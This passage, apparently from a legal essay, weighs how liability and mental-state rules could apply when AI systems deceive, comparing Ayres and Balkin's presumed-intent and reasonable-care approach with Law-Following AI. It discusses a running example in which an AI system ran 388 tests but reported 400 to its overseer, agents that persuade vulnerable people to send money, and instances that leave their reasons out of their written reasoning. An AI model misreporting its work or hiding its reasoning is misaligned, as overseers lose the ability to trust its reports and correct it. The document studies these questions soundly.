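The UK offence of failure to prevent fraud exempts an organisation that was itself the victim, which would always include an operator deceived by its own AI system. A counterpart for AI would have to drop this exemption where the deception went on to harm outsiders. The current offence also requires a guilty "person", so it wouldn't apply to a false statement made only by software.

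### The case for dropping intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intent and AI has none, people could escape liability by letting software act for them. One remedy they propose is to presume, where the law requires intent, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to require the people who design, maintain and use the program to have acted reasonably, where the law would require a human to have acted knowingly, purposely or recklessly.

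They argue that the law sometimes asks what a person thought in order to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats understood their effect, partly so that fear of prosecution wouldn't silence innocent speakers. A program has no such freedom, and fear can't keep it from speaking.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents crimes when someone asks about a person's record. They would ask whether the model's designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing the model and warning users, rather than whether the model lied, a question they think makes no sense.

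This approach works well on the billing example. In all four versions, the system ran 388 tests and reported 400. A simple program comparing the two numbers would have caught the error, whatever its cause. An engineer could probably show that the vendor was careless to leave out such a check, without proving anything about what the instances knew.

The presumption of intent is harder to defend. Ayres and Balkin support it with legal authority about actors who know that a result is certain or nearly certain. Many more results are merely foreseeable, and failing to avoid those is ordinarily negligence. The presumption also brings back the problem of divided knowledge, because a court would still have to decide whose information to use. Anyone who had seen both the tester's results and the writer's report could have foreseen the engineer's false belief, but the writer could not.

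Ayres and Balkin's argument about freedom also doesn't fully carry over to fraud. Fear of liability can't deter a program from speaking, but it can deter the company that decides whether to publish the program's output, which is what defenders of strict scienter rules worry about. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI, but under their rule a company might get a higher one. Investors would have to prove scienter if a press officer wrote a false announcement, but only unreasonable conduct if a model wrote it. After *Hochfelder*, Congress would probably have to act before that lower standard could apply in investor suits.

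Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy proposed something similar in the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023). Ayres and Balkin note that the bill would have removed the scienter requirement for certain securities violations involving AI and imposed strict liability unless the person responsible took reasonable steps to prevent them. The senators introduced another bill of the same name in August 2026.

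### The case for keeping mental-state terms

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that obey them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would have duties but no rights. Many legal duties refer to a state of mind, so the proposal needs a way to attribute one to software.

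They answer that an intention is arguably, at least in large part, a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end. Software can have such a plan or disposition without having feelings. If an AI agent repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its operator, it is hard to describe its behavior without saying that it intended to get the money.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could presume an AI "knows" whatever information someone put into it while it was running. The court could also use the AI's instructions, training and written reasoning as evidence of its aims, and eventually scientific examination of its internal workings. They warn against treating innocent-looking reasoning as proof of innocence. They would consider letting jurors weigh all of this evidence together, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes for corporations.

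The presumption about knowledge gives clear answers for a single instance. The tester knew about the missing tests and the writer didn't. The answer is less clear if "an AI" means the whole system. O'Keefe and colleagues compare part of their rule to one under which a company has notice of its own records. By that comparison, a system might count as knowing everything in its memory store, including notes that no instance on the job had opened. That would bring back collective knowledge. Diamantis' approach could do the same for intent, because he treats a corporation as a single agent.

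Like Ayres and Balkin, O'Keefe and colleagues consider rules for AI that leave out the mental state, so the two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. An agent might break such a rule if it made a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. *Law-Following AI* calls this "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human offence. The main difference is that Ayres and Balkin put the duty entirely on people and companies, while O'Keefe and colleagues would also put one on the agent. *The Phantom Agent* takes a middle position, treating AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without giving the system any legal status.

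### What each approach would get wrong

| Approach | What someone must prove | Likely false finding of deception or fault | Likely miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental state of one instance | It had the truth and acted so that the overseer would believe something else | Innocent conduct that looks guilty because the written reasoning is ambiguous | An instance that leaves its reasons out of its written reasoning |
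| Presumed intention | The overseer's false belief was a foreseeable result | An accident, if the court pools the whole system's information | A deception that depends on an unforeseeable chain of events |
| Reasonable care by people | A sensible precaution would have prevented the false report | A precaution that looks obvious only in hindsight | Deliberate deception that got past good safeguards |
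| Effect alone, as in the Beijing statement | The system can consistently mislead its designers or regulators | A confusing or badly built system | A single serious deception |

How much these errors matter depends on what follows from a finding. An unnecessary incident report does a developer fairly little harm. California, New York and Illinois exempt such reports from public-records requests and let developers amend them. A broad test that ignores intent is therefore reasonable for reporting. It would be much less reasonable in a contract that required a company to withdraw a model for deceiving its overseers, because the company might withdraw a sound model over a faulty script.

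An adjudicator can apply a mental-state test only if someone has kept transcripts of what the agents did. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published documents, but it has no similar rule for these transcripts. If the law required proof of an instance's intent, it would be harder to hold a developer liable if it deleted transcripts every week than if it kept them. Under a standard of reasonable care, deleting them could be evidence of fault.
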